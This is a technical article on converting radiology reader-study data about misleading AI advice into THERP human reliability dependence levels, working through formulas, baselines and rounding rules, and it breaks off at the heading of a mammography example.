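# Turning reader-study results on wrong AI advice into human reliability dependence levels

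## Reader studies, human error probabilities and the five dependence levels

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now helps radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, look for cancer and other diseases. In a common arrangement, the software marks what looks suspicious and a radiologist makes the decision, so the radiologist acts as a safety check on the software. To estimate how often patients go home undiagnosed after the AI misses their cancer, a risk analyst needs the probability that the radiologist also misses the cancer in those particular patients.

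Medical researchers run reader studies, in which several experts judge the same cases with or without AI output. Some of these studies measure how much accuracy falls when the output is wrong. Engineers, mostly in the nuclear industry, practise human reliability analysis, which uses five "dependence levels" to describe how much one failure raises the probability of the next. Nobody appears to have published a way to convert reader-study results into dependence levels. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty is in choosing which numbers to use.

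AI misses are common enough to need such a number. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested a commercial system on archived breast X-rays. With the threshold set so that 90% of examinations counted as negative, the negative group contained 1,539 of the 7,789 cancers (19.8%). With a more cautious threshold, at which only half of the examinations counted as negative, that group still contained 363 cancers.

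### What a reader study measures

The readers in such a study all judge the same cases, and the researchers know the right answer for each, usually from a biopsy or later follow-up. Calling a diseased case healthy is a false negative, and calling a healthy case diseased is a false positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader calls healthy.

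Even experienced readers can miss almost a third of cancers in mammography, X-ray imaging of the breast. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, sensitivity without AI was 56.9% for junior residents, 55.4% for senior residents and 68.5% for consultants. Specificity ranged from 94.6% to 96.7%.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a small example of the design. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless anatomy. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

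The study's 360 readings carry less information than 360 independent readings would, because a confusing scan tends to confuse all nine readers. The effective sample size is the number of independent readings that would carry the same information as these clustered ones.

An AI-wrong case is one in which the AI output shown to the reader is incorrect. The error may come from a real tool, or it may be a planted error, meaning a wrong suggestion that the researchers chose themselves to see who would follow it.

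Most test sets are also enriched, meaning that they contain far more disease, or far more AI errors, than a clinic would see. Researchers have little choice about this. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. At the 0.6% rate they assume for ordinary screening, one or two of 220 women would have had cancer.

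Enrichment does not change the definitions of sensitivity and specificity, but it may change how people read. Every radiologist has an operating point, the degree of suspicion above which they recall a patient. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists shift this point without noticing when AI triage gives them a set of cases with an unusual share of cancers. An enriched test set also has an unusual share of cancers, so it may cause the same shift.

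### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea, which predates medical AI, to human factors research in aviation. Anchoring is the tendency for a suggested answer to shift a person's judgement towards it, whether the suggestion came from a machine, a colleague or the patient's old file.

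Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give mammography examples of automation bias and anchoring. In the automation bias example, the AI flags nothing, and a busy radiologist signs the report as negative without looking closely and misses a small tumour. In the anchoring example, the radiologist notices faint spikes at the edge of a lesion, a warning sign, but drops the concern after seeing that the AI has given the lesion a low malignancy score.

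The distinction affects what researchers count. Some reserve "anchoring" for the second pattern and measure it with a revision rate, the share of initially correct readings that a reader changes to the wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. To calculate this rate, they must record the reader's answer before the AI output appears.

Other studies record only the final answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted a trainee's response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This rule also counts trainees who would have made the same mistake without AI. The number of wrong answers that agree with the AI is therefore an upper limit on the AI's influence, and researchers need an unaided baseline to find out how many of them the AI caused.

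The psychological reason for a missed cancer does not change the outcome for the patient. A risk analyst wants the probability that both the AI and the human miss the cancer, whatever the reason, and human reliability analysis works with probabilities of that kind.

### Human error probabilities and linked failures

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes how analysts estimate the chance of human error in running a plant. The analysts visit the site, talk through the procedures with the operators and break each job into steps. They give every plausible error a probability and adjust it for factors such as stress or the influence of an earlier step. The results go into a larger risk assessment, along with the failure rates of pumps and valves.

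The underlying method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) base it on the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person fails at a given task. Where records exist, they estimate the HEP as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error.

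That definition also applies to image reading. Each cancer is one opportunity for a miss, so the HEP for a miss is 1 minus sensitivity, which is 31.5% for the Singapore consultants. The HEP for a false alarm is 1 minus specificity, or 4% for the same consultants. These rates depend heavily on the denominator. Conti and colleagues cite an error rate of only 3% to 6% for practising radiologists, but that figure covers radiological interpretations in general, not cancers alone.

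Swain and Guttmann distinguish three probabilities:

- The basic HEP, written *k*, is the probability of failing at a task that nothing else influences. For a radiologist who checks an AI, it is the probability that the check fails when nothing before it has had an effect. A value of *k* means little until one also knows which cases it comes from.
- The conditional HEP, written *C* here, is the probability that the human check fails given that the AI has failed and the reader has seen its output.
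- The joint HEP is the probability that a whole set of tasks goes wrong. The equivalent here is the probability that the AI and the radiologist both fail, which equals the AI's failure probability multiplied by *C*.

That last multiplication can use *k*, which is much easier to find, only if the radiologist does no worse on the cancers that the AI missed than on the rest. In that case, an AI that misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist who misses 30% would together miss 3%. Whaley and Kelly (2012) explain in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a paper on a later method that borrows THERP's levels, that two events are dependent when one changes the likelihood of the other, and that multiplying their separate probabilities then no longer gives the probability of both.

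In an experiment by Sossavi et al., a second radiologist reviewed each case with the first reader's marks in view. The first reader was sometimes an AI and sometimes a colleague. Across 368 readings of a breast with cancer, first readers missed 52 (14.1%) and second readers missed 45 (12.2%). If their errors were independent, multiplying the two rates, which the paper does not do, would predict about 6 cancers missed by both readers. Both missed 32, about five times as many. Second readers missed 62% of the cancers that the first reader had missed and 4% of those that the first reader had caught.

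A link like that can arise because the first opinion swayed the second reader, or because some of the cancers were hard for anybody to see. The second cause is called shared difficulty, meaning the dependence that exists even without advice because cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people. Swain and Guttmann draw a similar line between direct dependence, where one outcome changes the chance of the next, and common-cause dependence, where one background condition affects both. Their example is a person who writes a 3 that looks like an 8 on a tax return and later checks the sums. The person misreads the digit both times, but the first mistake does not cause the second.

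The archive of a million screening examinations can be used to study shared difficulty without the influence of advice, because the researchers ran the AI after the radiologists had read the images. Of the 7,789 cancers, 1,812 were interval cancers, which come to light between two screening rounds after a negative result. The rest were detected at screening. At the 90% threshold, the AI called 61.6% of the interval cancers negative, against 7.1% of the screen-detected ones. It follows from these counts that 73% of the cancers the AI missed had also escaped screening, compared with 11% of the cancers it flagged. The 73% is too high to serve as a human error rate, because some interval cancers were probably not visible on the earlier image, but the gap between 73% and 11% arose without any AI advice.

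### The five equations

Analysts seldom have counts like these for a control room. Swain and Guttmann therefore treated dependence as a continuum from none to total and marked five points on it. Yang and Park (2026) give the resulting equations in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* and note that the equations' fixed values lack a documented technical basis. Each equation converts the second task's basic HEP into its conditional HEP after the first task has failed. The last two columns show the results for basic HEPs of 0.01 and 0.29.

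| Dependence level | Conditional HEP | *k* = 0.01 | *k* = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.010 | 0.290 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.060 | 0.326 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.151 | 0.391 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.645 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The equations are weighted averages of *k* and certain failure, which has a probability of 1. Low dependence mixes one part certain failure with 19 parts *k*, moderate dependence mixes one part with six, and high dependence mixes them equally. The weight on certain failure is the degree of dependence, *d*, which is the share of the distance from *k* to 1 that the earlier failure adds. It is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence.

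The tax return example illustrates the levels. Swain and Guttmann judge dependence between a sum and its check to be high when someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it up again in the same way. Adding from the bottom up the second time reduces dependence to low, and for plain arithmetic, waiting a day reduces it to zero. Dependence is complete when a client gives a tax firm false but believable records, because the firm has nothing else to check them against. Bell and Swain describe a control room where one operator works the safety panels while another is busy on the telephone. They assign high dependence because they expect the second operator to catch the first one's errors about half the time.

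In the column where *k* is 0.01, moving from zero to complete dependence multiplies the conditional HEP by 100, and even moving from zero to low multiplies it by six, so a wrong choice of level can ruin the analysis. In the column where *k* is 0.29, moving from zero to complete dependence multiplies the conditional HEP by only about 3.4, and zero and low dependence differ by less than four percentage points.

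The first column represents the kind of task THERP was designed for. Swain and Guttmann write that people perform most tasks in a nuclear plant correctly at least 99% of the time, and their table of worked values stops at a basic HEP of 0.25. Expert image reading falls outside that range. All three groups of readers in Singapore had a miss rate above 0.29, so the second column, if anything, understates their error rate.

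Many analysts remember low, moderate and high dependence as flat probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5. This shortcut is harmless in a control room but fails here, because Bell and Swain allow the rounded values only where the basic HEP is 0.01 or less. For a reader who misses 29% of cancers unaided, setting low dependence to 0.05 would mean that the chance of missing a cancer falls from 29% to 5% once the AI has missed it.

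For errors this common, the basic HEP matters about as much as the dependence level. For the Singapore consultants, *k* is 0.315, and moving from zero to moderate dependence raises the conditional HEP to 0.413. Keeping zero dependence but replacing the consultants with senior residents raises it to 0.446. An analyst who argues at length about the level but borrows *k* from whatever study is at hand is probably misdirecting effort.

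### A machine in the place of the first person

In its standard form, THERP applies these equations to two human actions. Person A does a task, person B checks it, and A's failure makes B's failure more likely. Using the equations for AI relies on an analogy in which the AI takes the place of person A.

The swap causes no mathematical problem, because a probability can be conditioned on any kind of event. It is also compatible with the nuclear literature. Swain and Guttmann write of dependence between "system events and the human reaction to them" as well as between human actions, and Whaley and Kelly allow the first event to be a hardware failure. Most of the practical methods, however, assume that the first event is a human action. In the newer dependency model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, the analyst still begins with the failure of a first human action and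 asks how it changes the setting for the next.

The analogy is weaker in explaining why failures occur together. Whaley and Kelly attribute dependence between larger human actions to mindset. Operators misread the situation and carry that misreading into their next actions. A radiologist does not inherit a mindset from the software. If a false belief forms, it forms when the radiologist sees the output, perhaps after a correct first impression.

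Whaley and Kelly also explain that new information can break the link if it is strong enough to change the operators' understanding. In their worked example, a crew overlooks a falling coolant level, but Whaley and Kelly set dependence to zero because the pumps would soon start to labour and set off alarms. An overlooked tumour sets off no alarm, and the only evidence against the AI is in the image, where the radiologist has to find it.

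THERP's guidelines for choosing a dependence level also transfer poorly to AI advice. Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to expect more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and space, and when two people are similar in training, status and responsibility. The first guideline suggests strong dependence for an AI mark, because the mark appears on the image the radiologist is reading, but the second has no obvious meaning for software.

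Some evidence also suggests that people treat a machine's opinion differently from a colleague's. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from the AI. Most of that difference came from rejecting the AI's false alarms, so it gives little reassurance about missed cancers. Knowing whether a human or an AI had read first also had an effect. Second readers corrected a first-reader error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and in 13.6% when they did not. A dependence level that an analyst has justified for two human colleagues may therefore be wrong for a human and an AI, even on identical images.

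So the equations apply to AI better than the advice on how to choose among them does. Swain and Guttmann regarded the levels as a fallback for analysts without data, and wrote that analysts should use measurements of dependence where they exist. A reader study that includes cases where the AI is wrong provides such a measurement if it also supplies a usable value of *k*.

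## How an accuracy drop becomes a degree of dependence

In an invented example, radiologists find 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but only 39% of the same cancers when shown AI output that wrongly clears them. On these cases, the basic HEP is *k* = 0.29 and the conditional HEP is *C* = 0.61.

All five THERP equations have the same form and differ only in the degree of dependence, *d*:

*C* = *k* + *d*(1 − *k*)

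Solving for *d* gives the conversion formula:

*d* = (*C* − *k*)/(1 − *k*)

For the radiologists, *d* is 0.32/0.71, or 0.45. Reader studies usually report accuracy rather than error, so it helps to rewrite the formula in terms of success. Subtracting both sides of the first equation from 1 gives 1 − *C* = (1 − *d*)(1 − *k*). Here 1 − *C* is accuracy with wrong advice and 1 − *k* is accuracy without advice, so

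*d* = 1 − (accuracy with wrong advice)/(accuracy without advice)

as long as both accuracies come from the same cases. The degree of dependence is therefore the proportional loss of accuracy. Wrong advice costs these radiologists 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have found. "Accuracy" means sensitivity if the AI-wrong cases are all missed cancers, and specificity if they are all false alarms.

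The raw drop of 32 percentage points equals *d*(1 − *k*), so it is smaller than *d* whenever readers make any errors unaided. The same drop gives *d* = 0.34 for readers who start at 95% accuracy and *d* = 0.80 for readers who start at 40%, because the second group loses four fifths of its unaided accuracy. In a control room, where *k* is 0.01 or less, the raw drop and *d* are nearly equal, so confusing them does little harm.

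### Estimating dependence from failure counts

Yang and Park apply the same relation to data from a nuclear plant simulator. They fold the five THERP equations into one, in which the degree of dependence is a percentage, *a*, that can take any value from 0 to 100. They then substitute counts for probabilities. If *w* participants fail the first task and *m* of those also fail the second, *C* is *m*/*w*, and

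*a* = 100(*m* − *wk*)/(*w*(1 − *k*))

Dividing the top and bottom by *w* turns this back into the conversion formula, multiplied by 100.

The participants were students who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. Yang and Park used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. Their table of examples has eight pairs of tasks, each with 12 to 16 trials, and the estimates range from 19.9% to 100%. Six of the eight estimates are based on a single trial in which both tasks failed. In one of the two pairs estimated at 100%, only one of 16 participants failed the first task, and that person also failed the second. If another participant had failed the first task but not the second, the estimate would have been about 50%.

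Two other pairs have an estimate of 53.3%, but no whole number of first-task failures gives that percentage with one or two joint failures. The two failure rates probably have different denominators, 15 trials for the joint failures and 16 for the first task. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty from so few failures.

The choice of *k* matters more. Yang and Park assume that earlier actions had already influenced every action in the experiment, so they could not get an error rate free of dependence from the data. They took *k* = 0.001 from the SPAR-H method instead. With a *k* that small, the formula barely changes the observed rate. In one pair of tasks, one of the five participants who failed the first task also failed the second, which is a rate of 20%, and the formula gives an estimate of 19.9%.

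The students' error rate was much higher than 0.001. A third of them failed step 8.4 of the startup procedure, the second task in one of the 53.3% pairs. Yang and Park do not use that third as *k*, but doing so would lower the estimate for the pair to 30%. A third is probably too high, since it includes failures that earlier mistakes helped to cause, so the choice of baseline alone leaves a wide range of fair values, from 30% to 53%.

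In a reader study, researchers can measure *k* instead of borrowing it, because the unaided readings are by design free of the AI's influence.

### Where 5%, 15% and 50% came from

An analyst who has calculated *d* = 0.45 will want to compare it with the THERP levels, and it is fair to ask how much authority those levels have. Yang and Park are right that they have no documented technical basis, but the handbook does give reasons for them. Swain and Guttmann wanted points that "will lead to believable answers" for the error probabilities usual in nuclear plants. They chose 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance from *k* to 1 and called them "interim values". (The moderate equation uses 1/7, which is 14.3%.)

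They had considered two alternatives. One placed the levels at equal steps on a logarithmic scale. For two tasks with a basic HEP of 0.003 each, low dependence on that scale gave a joint failure probability of about 0.00004, which they thought far too small for human work. The other placed the levels at roughly 25%, 50% and 75%. They discarded it because the first step was too big. For two tasks with a basic HEP of 0.01 each, going from zero to low dependence raised the joint probability from 0.0001 to 0.0025. They put no level between high and complete dependence because the joint probability can at most double between the two, so another level would hardly have changed it.

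Both objections hold only when *k* is very small. At *k* = 0.29, the logarithmic scale would give conditional HEPs of 0.40, 0.54 and 0.73 for low, moderate and high dependence. All three are higher than THERP's 0.33, 0.39 and 0.65, so the objection that the scale is too optimistic no longer applies. On the 25% scheme, low dependence would raise the conditional HEP from 0.29 to 0.47, an increase of about 60%, compared with a 25-fold increase in the control-room example. Swain and Guttmann might well have chosen other numbers if they had been writing about image reading.

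Swain and Guttmann expected the dependence values to change. Their handbook describes work on dependence as continuing, though they doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem. Yang and Park cite the handbook's recommendation to revise the values as data arrived. Little revision followed, and Hamza, in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, describes progress since THERP as slow. Hamza names SPAR-H and the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program as widely used methods that still contain a version of THERP's dependence model.

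### Three possible baselines

The formula needs a value of *k*, and a reader study can provide up to three. Suppose the radiologists in the example miss 15% of all cancers in the test set when they work unaided, and with AI they miss 8% of the cancers it correctly flags.

| Baseline used for *k* | *k* | *d* when *C* = 0.61 | What *d* includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided error on the AI-wrong cases | 0.29 | 0.45 | Influence of the wrong advice |
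| Unaided error on all cases | 0.15 | 0.54 | Influence and shared difficulty |
| Error with AI when the AI is right | 0.08 | 0.58 | Influence, shared difficulty and the benefit of correct advice |

The last of these is not a basic HEP, because a correct AI mark has already influenced the radiologist. The mark has probably lowered the error rate, so using that rate as *k* counts the mark's benefit as part of the harm done by wrong advice.

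Some studies, however, have no unaided readings and report only how readers did when the AI was right and when it was wrong. THERP has a second set of equations for what happens after the first task succeeds, which reduce the error probability from *k* to (1 − *d*)*k*. Subtracting this from *C* = *k* + *d*(1 − *k*) leaves *d*. For these studies, then, the raw percentage-point difference between AI-wrong and AI-right cases is the degree of dependence. In the example it is 0.61 − 0.08 = 0.53, and the implied *k* is 0.08/0.47, or 0.17.

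This shortcut assumes that correct advice influences readers as strongly as wrong advice does, and that both groups of cases would be equally hard without AI. Nobody can check either assumption without the missing unaided readings, so the result is a rough estimate at best.

Analysts can also go wrong by taking *k* from the overall error rate of readers who use the AI, because that rate already includes the effect being measured. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) gives an example in which *k* is an overall rate of this kind. A first event has probability 0.7 and a second has probability 0.04. The second can follow the first at most 0.04/0.7, or 5.7%, of the time, since a higher figure would push its overall probability above 0.04. THERP's complete dependence would set this conditional probability at 100%. Herberger and Boring also prove that the THERP equations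 are consistent with Bayes' law only if both events have the same overall probability.

The criticism is much weaker if *k* is the error rate in isolation, because dependence can then raise the overall rate. But the ceiling is useful for checking reader-study data. If an AI misses 20% of cancers and radiologists using it miss 12% overall, they can miss at most 60% of the cancers the AI misses. A higher figure for *C* would mean the numbers came from different sets of cases.

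### Separating shared difficulty from influence

Of the two remaining baselines, neither is wrong. They answer different questions, and the gap between them is shared difficulty.

Shared difficulty can raise radiologists' miss rate on the cancers an AI misses, even when they receive no advice. Suppose a fifth of cancers are hard to see. The AI misses 30% of the hard ones and 5% of the others, or 10% overall. Radiologists working unaided miss 43% of the hard ones and 8% of the others, or 15% overall. Among the cancers that the AI misses, 60% are hard, so the unaided radiologists miss 0.6 × 43% + 0.4 × 8%, or 29%, of that group, which is nearly double their overall rate.

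*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) similarly distinguishes "static" causal dependence, such as two actions that rely on the same confusing procedure, from "dynamic" causal dependence, such as a first failure that adds stress or leaves less time for the second action. Shared difficulty fits the static description, with a hard image in place of the confusing procedure. Influence is closer to the dynamic kind, since the AI's wrong output becomes part of the information available to the radiologist.

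The two parts combine by multiplication. In the running example, accuracy is 85% over all cases without AI, 71% on the AI-wrong cases without AI, and 39% on the AI-wrong cases with the wrong output in view. The step from 85% to 71% is shared difficulty, and the step from 71% to 39% is influence. Since 39/85 = (71/85) × (39/71), and each ratio is 1 minus a degree of dependence,

(1 − total *d*) = (1 − shared-difficulty *d*) × (1 − influence *d*)

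The numbers are 0.46 = 0.84 × 0.55. Subtracting each from 1 gives a *d* of 0.16 for shared difficulty, 0.45 for influence and 0.54 for the total. Adding the two parts would give about 0.62, which is too high because wrong advice can only spoil readings that difficulty has not already spoiled.

Swain and Guttmann thought that separating common-cause from direct dependence was not very useful in practice, and they made a single judgment of the overall effect. That was reasonable for a control room, where nobody can rerun an accident with the first operator's mistake hidden from the second, but researchers running a reader study can hide the AI's output. Separating the two also helps show how much a hospital could gain by changing its procedures. If radiologists never saw the AI's output before deciding, its influence would disappear and their miss rate on these cancers would fall from 61% to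 29%, but not to 15%, because the cancers would still be hard to see.

The right baseline depends on the error rate already in the risk model. Many models will start from a single miss rate for all cancers, because hospitals and published studies usually have that figure. Such a model needs the total *d*. With a starting rate of 0.15, a *d* of 0.54 gives the correct miss rate of 0.61. A model that starts from the miss rate on cancers the AI tends to miss needs only the influence part of *d*. With a starting rate of 0.29, a *d* of 0.45 also gives 0.61. The same applies to a model that sorts cancers by difficulty, provided the sorting captures whatever makes the AI fail.

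Mixing the two causes errors in both directions. An analyst who combines 0.29 with the total *d* of 0.54 gets a conditional HEP of 0.67. This counts shared difficulty twice, through the higher starting rate and again through *d*, and predicts 64 too many double misses for every 1,000 cancers that the AI misses. Combining 0.15 with only the influence part of *d* gives 0.53, which leaves out shared difficulty and predicts 77 too few. The second mistake is easy to make because the careful studies compare readers with themselves on the same AI-wrong cases, and so report only influence, while the easiest miss rate to find is usually the one for all cases.

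The all-case baseline changes with the mix of cases in the test set, so a *d* calculated from it may not suit a clinic with a different mix.

### Readers who change their minds

Both accuracies in the formula are totals, so they don't show changes that cancel out. Suppose readers make 100 unaided readings of the AI-wrong cases and get 71 right and 29 wrong. After they see the wrong advice and answer again, 35 of the 71 correct answers become wrong and 3 of the 29 wrong answers become correct. The total with advice is again 39 correct.

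The revision rate is 35/71, or 0.49, while *d* is 0.45. The difference comes from the three readings that improved. In general, if *r* is the revision rate and *g* is the share of initially wrong readings that become correct,

*d* = *r* − *gk*/(1 − *k*)

so the revision rate is never lower than *d*, and the two are equal only if no wrong reading improves.

A reader can correct a mistake after seeing wrong AI advice. When the only choice is between cancer and no cancer, a reader who is already wrong agrees with the wrong AI and has little reason to change their answer, but a second look at the image can still change an uncertain judgement. When there are several possible diagnoses, a reader may also reject the AI's wrong suggestion, reconsider, and drop a different wrong answer. The correction term grows with *k*. It is negligible at *k* = 0.01, but at *k* = 0.5 each percentage point of *g*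 lowers *d* by a full point.

The revision rate is the right measure for studying anchoring, because the net change understates how many readers gave up a correct answer. The net change is the right measure for estimating the risk of a double miss. Using the revision rate of 0.49 in place of *d* in the THERP equation would predict a miss rate of 64%, when the actual rate was 61%.

The revision rate also has a practical drawback. Readers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI output may be more reluctant to follow it than readers in a clinic where the marks are on the image from the start, who have no first answer to defend. Some revisions would also happen without AI, because people change their minds on a second look, and only a control group that looks twice without advice can show how many.

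### When wrong advice seems to help

The conversion formula can give a negative *d*. If the radiologists found 75% of the cancers with wrong advice and 71% without it, *d* would be 1 − 75/71, or −0.06. Chance will often produce such a result in a small study. The effect could also be real, for example if an obviously wrong AI mark makes readers more careful.

Swain and Guttmann describe negative dependence, as when a person takes extra care after making a mistake or rivals enjoy catching each other's mistakes. They left it out of the model because cooperation is normal in a nuclear plant and the negative cases are rare. Yang and Park follow them by setting every negative estimate to zero. Herberger and Boring object to the omission and propose negative levels that mirror the positive ones. Their example is an operator who fails to start one pump and is then more likely to succeed with the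 next.

Omitting negative values of *d* makes almost no difference for control rooms. The lowest possible *d* is −*k*/(1 − *k*), reached when the second person never fails. That is only −0.01 at *k* = 0.01, but −0.41 at *k* = 0.29. Readers have much more room to improve, so a model that cannot represent improvement leaves out more for them.

Setting negative values to zero causes the most error when an analyst does it before averaging. Suppose wrong advice has no effect, but by chance one group of readers comes out at +0.10 and another at −0.10. Their average is correctly zero. If the analyst first changes the −0.10 to zero, the average becomes 0.05, which is exactly THERP's value for low dependence, even though there is no dependence. It is safer to pool all the readings, calculate *d* once, and replace a negative result with zero only at the end, if the risk model requires it. A similar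 problem affects Yang and Park's eight examples. Under their rule, a pair of tasks that nobody failed together would count as zero, but their table has no such pair, so the average of the eight is probably higher than the typical dependence between tasks in that simulator.

### Rounding to a level

To get a THERP level, an analyst has to round *d*. The analyst can round to the nearest level, with cut-offs halfway between neighbouring values, or always round up to the next level.

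| Level | *d* when rounding to the nearest level | *d* when rounding up |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Below 0.025 | 0 or below |
| Low | 0.025 to 0.096 | Above 0, up to 0.05 |
| Moderate | 0.096 to 0.32 | Above 0.05, up to 0.143 |
| High | 0.32 to 0.75 | Above 0.143, up to 0.5 |
| Complete | Above 0.75 | Above 0.5 |

The influence part of the running example, 0.45, is high under both rules. The total, 0.54, is high under the first rule but complete under the second. An analyst who rounded up would therefore assume that radiologists never catch a cancer the AI has missed, although they catch 39%.

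The handbook gives some support for rounding up. Swain and Guttmann advise choosing the higher level when in doubt between two, so as not to underestimate the chance that both tasks fail. But their advice is for someone judging dependence from a description of the job, and it is harder to justify when a measurement is clearly closer to the lower level. If the measurement is uncertain, a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty more directly than a fixed rule does.

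Rounding up, though meant to be cautious, can also lower the estimated number of missed cancers. As the handbook points out, a higher dependence level gives a more optimistic estimate of the chance that both tasks succeed. Suppose that the AI misses 10% of cancers, *k* is 0.15, and the analyst applies THERP's equations both to the cancers the AI misses and to those it finds. With *d* = 0.54, radiologists miss 61% of the cancers the AI misses and 7% of those it finds, or about 12.3% of all cancers. Under complete dependence, they miss every cancer the AI misses and none that it finds, or 10% of all cancers. Rounding up to complete dependence therefore lowers the total by almost a fifth, and it lowers the total whenever the AI's miss rate is below *k*.

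Nearest-level rounding has smaller errors, but the gap between high and complete dependence is so wide that *d* can still be off by as much as 0.25. At *k* = 0.29, that shifts the conditional HEP by up to 18 percentage points. The baseline also still matters after rounding. *d* values of 0.45 and 0.54 both round to high dependence, which gives a conditional HEP of 0.645 when *k* is 0.29 and 0.575 when *k* is 0.15. The measured value, 0.61, lies between them.

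### Whether a measured *C* makes the levels unnecessary

One objection is that the study already measured *C*, the number the risk analyst wanted. Converting *C* to *d*, rounding *d* to a level and calculating *C* again from that level only produces a less accurate version of the original.

Swain and Guttmann would have agreed, at least for a plant just like the one that supplied the data. They bypass their own model in an example about a technician who sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. When a second instrument also seems to need adjusting, the technician should become suspicious, and they put the probability that the technician does not at 0.1. They use this figure directly because none of the five levels describes the situation well. Cheng and colleagues criticize predefined levels for a different reason: a level does not show why two failures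 occur together. "High" could reflect a hard image or a persuasive AI mark. Yang and Park conclude from the spread of their estimates that a single level cannot adequately represent the dependence between human actions.

The case for converting is stronger when the analyst's radiologists differ from those in the study. Suppose they are more skilled and would miss only 20% of the AI-wrong cancers when unaided, instead of 29%. Copying *C* = 0.61 would ignore their greater skill. Keeping *d* at 0.45 gives *C* = 0.56, which seems more sensible. But this calculation needs only *d*, with no rounding, and it assumes that *d* doesn't change with skill.

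That assumption is open to doubt. In an appendix to the handbook, the statistician R. G. Easterling suggests multiplying the odds of failure by a constant instead. For fairly strong dependence he uses a factor of 100, which turns a basic HEP of 0.01 into about 0.5, the same as THERP's high level. The two approaches therefore agree in a control room, but at *k* = 0.29 high dependence multiplies the odds by only 4.4. In the running example, the odds rise by a factor of 3.8. Applying that factor to the better radiologists gives a conditional HEP of 0.49, compared with 0.56 from a constant *d*.

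The aneurysm study suggests that neither rule is reliable across levels of experience. Inexperienced and very experienced readers had the same *k*, but *d* was 0.63 for the inexperienced readers and zero for the very experienced ones. A formula based only on *k* would have predicted the same *d* for both groups. The samples are tiny, but an analyst would be wise to look for a study with similar readers before adjusting anything.

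The levels are still useful mostly because they are convenient. Existing risk models and their guidance use these categories, and a reviewer who knows THERP can quickly compare "high" with the levels assigned elsewhere in the same model. Hamza notes that the NRC's good-practice guidance calls for high dependence as the default in a first screening of human failures that occur in the same sequence. An analyst has to justify any departure from that default, and a *d* of 0.05 from a suitable reader study would be a reason for one. The measured *C* is still the better input for the final calculation. Where a model accepts only a level, the documentation should also include the unrounded *d* and the cases behind *k*.

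## Experiments with planted AI errors

Researchers can measure how far wrong advice misleads radiologists without waiting for a real tool to fail. They can invent the wrong advice, attach it to cases they choose and tell the readers that an AI produced it.

Researchers plant AI errors mainly to remove shared difficulty, which can account for many of the errors that people and real tools have in common. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a diagnostic AI's suggestions were hidden from physicians in some consultations. When the AI was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations where its suggestion was hidden and in 29 of 51 where they could see it.

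If researchers pick the cases for planted errors at random, those cases are on average no harder than the rest. Shared difficulty then no longer contributes to *d*, which measures only the AI's influence on the reader. Choosing a baseline is also easier, because the unaided error rate on the AI-wrong cases should match the rate on all cases, apart from chance.

An experiment with planted errors cannot supply the total *d*, because the shared-difficulty part must be measured in a study of a real tool. That part can be large. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists gave 93 diagnoses that matched a wrong prediction from a real AI, and 81 of them were also wrong in the unaided reading.

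Planted errors are again linked to case difficulty if researchers pick the cases by hand, because they want mistakes that readers might believe, and a wrong suggestion is easiest to believe on an ambiguous image. Small shifts on a graded scale have a similar effect even when the cases are chosen at random. If the planted advice is always one grade away from the truth, a competent radiologist might have given the same answer unaided on a borderline case, but it looks odd on a clear one, so the readers' errors will cluster on the borderline cases.

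Some researchers avoid planted errors. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI in their pathology experiment, partly because predictions made up by researchers could introduce bias. Invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The "AI" label may matter less. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label.

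None of these studies calculates a degree of dependence, so the values of *d* below are new conversions from their published accuracies and counts.

### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty mammograms

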